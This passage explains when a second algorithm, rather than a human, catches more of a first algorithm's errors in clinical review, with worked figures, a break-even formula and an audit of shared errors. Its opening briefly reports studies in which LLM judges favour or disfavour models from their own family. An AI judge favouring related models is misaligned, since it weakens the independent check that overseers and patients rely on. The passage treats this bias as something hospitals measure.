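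Some studies find less bias towards related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own families by 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 per cent harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings and found no significant family preference. The size of the bias depends on the judge and the task, so a hospital should test a model before asking it to arbitrate between a doctor and a related model.

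### When the machine catches more than the person

The figures in this example are assumed. An algorithm judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 wrong. A person who hasn't seen its answers would disagree with 70 of those errors, but a person who has seen them would disagree with only 35. A second algorithm that isn't given the first one's answers would disagree with 40 of the errors if it makes the other 60 itself, or 25 if it makes the other 75.

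Reviewers also object to some of the 900 correct answers. The blind human disputes 90, the exposed human 45 and the second algorithm 45.

| Second reviewer | Errors caught | Correct answers disputed | Disagreements to settle | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human | 70 | 90 | 160 | 30 |
| Exposed human | 35 | 45 | 80 | 65 |
| Algorithm that shares 60 errors | 40 | 45 | 85 | 60 |
| Algorithm that shares 75 errors | 25 | 45 | 70 | 75 |

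The last column assumes that an arbitrator settles every objection correctly, which the breast-screening panels did not manage.

A second algorithm that shares 60 errors with the first catches five more mistakes than a human who has seen the first answer, while one that shares 75 catches ten fewer. A human who hasn't seen the first answer catches 35 more, but also raises 45 more needless objections. Deference prevents those objections, which could matter a great deal if arbitrators are scarce or likely to overturn correct answers.

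The same comparison works with other figures. Let *s* be the share of the first algorithm's errors that the second repeats, *c* the share that a blind human catches, and *d* the share of those objections that the human loses after seeing the first answer. The second algorithm catches 1 − *s* of the errors, and the exposed human catches (1 − *d*)*c*. The algorithm catches more when:

1 − *s* > (1 − *d*)*c*

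In the example, *c* is 0.70 and *d* is 0.50, so the exposed human catches 0.35 of the errors. The algorithm does better only if *s*, the share of errors it repeats, is below the break-even value of 0.65. For a blind human, *d* is zero and the break-even value falls to 0.30.

The break-even can vary a great deal between reviewers. With false marks on the screen, inexperienced readers in the brain-scan experiment were right in 7 of 30 readings and very experienced readers in 19 of 30. A second algorithm would therefore do better than the inexperienced readers if it repeated fewer than 77 per cent of the false alarms, and better than the very experienced readers if it repeated fewer than 37 per cent. These limits are rough because few readers took part, but replacing a novice is clearly easier to justify than replacing an expert.

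### Measuring shared errors on past cases

A hospital can estimate *s* by running both algorithms on past cases whose correct answers it knows. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit of this kind for a clinician and a language model, and the same steps work for two algorithms:

1. Choose past cases and decide in advance what will count as the correct answer.
2. Have both reviewers judge each case from the same information, without seeing each other's answers.
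3. Count the cases in which both are right, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, and both are wrong.

Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician therefore makes 95 errors and the model 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so 15 is roughly twice the expected number. The researchers suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

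That threshold could exclude a useful reviewer. The model in their example repeats only 15 of the clinician's 95 errors, which makes *s* about 0.16, and it is right in the other 80 cases. If the alternative is a colleague who would catch half of the errors, the hospital should prefer the model, as long as it can handle the needless objections. A ratio to chance helps show whether two reviewers are alike, but choosing between reviewers requires *s*, *c* and *d*. To estimate *c* and *d*, the hospital could give human reviewers the same cases and show them the first answer in a random half.

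Only the first algorithm's errors provide information about *s*, so the audit has to be large. If the second algorithm repeats 60 of 100 errors, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could be above the 65 per cent break-even. If the first algorithm is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, finding 100 errors would take 2,000 cases. Testing against the 1.2 threshold takes even more data. At the error rates in Amoei and colleagues' example, a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

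The correct answers need to come from a source such as a biopsy or the patient's later history, not from the algorithms or their training labels. The cases should also be new to both algorithms, because a model may have memorised the answers to cases it was trained on. Some decisions, such as bail, have no complete record of correct answers.

An audit can also go out of date. Amoei and colleagues warn that an update can make a model more accurate overall while moving its remaining errors onto cases the other reviewer also gets wrong. They recommend a new audit after any material change.

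An average can also hide dangerous overlap. Two algorithms might share 40 per cent of their errors overall but 90 per cent of their missed aggressive cancers. Amoei and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to set a stricter limit on overlap for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm, and to use a tool only for the kinds of case where its errors differ from the other reviewer's.
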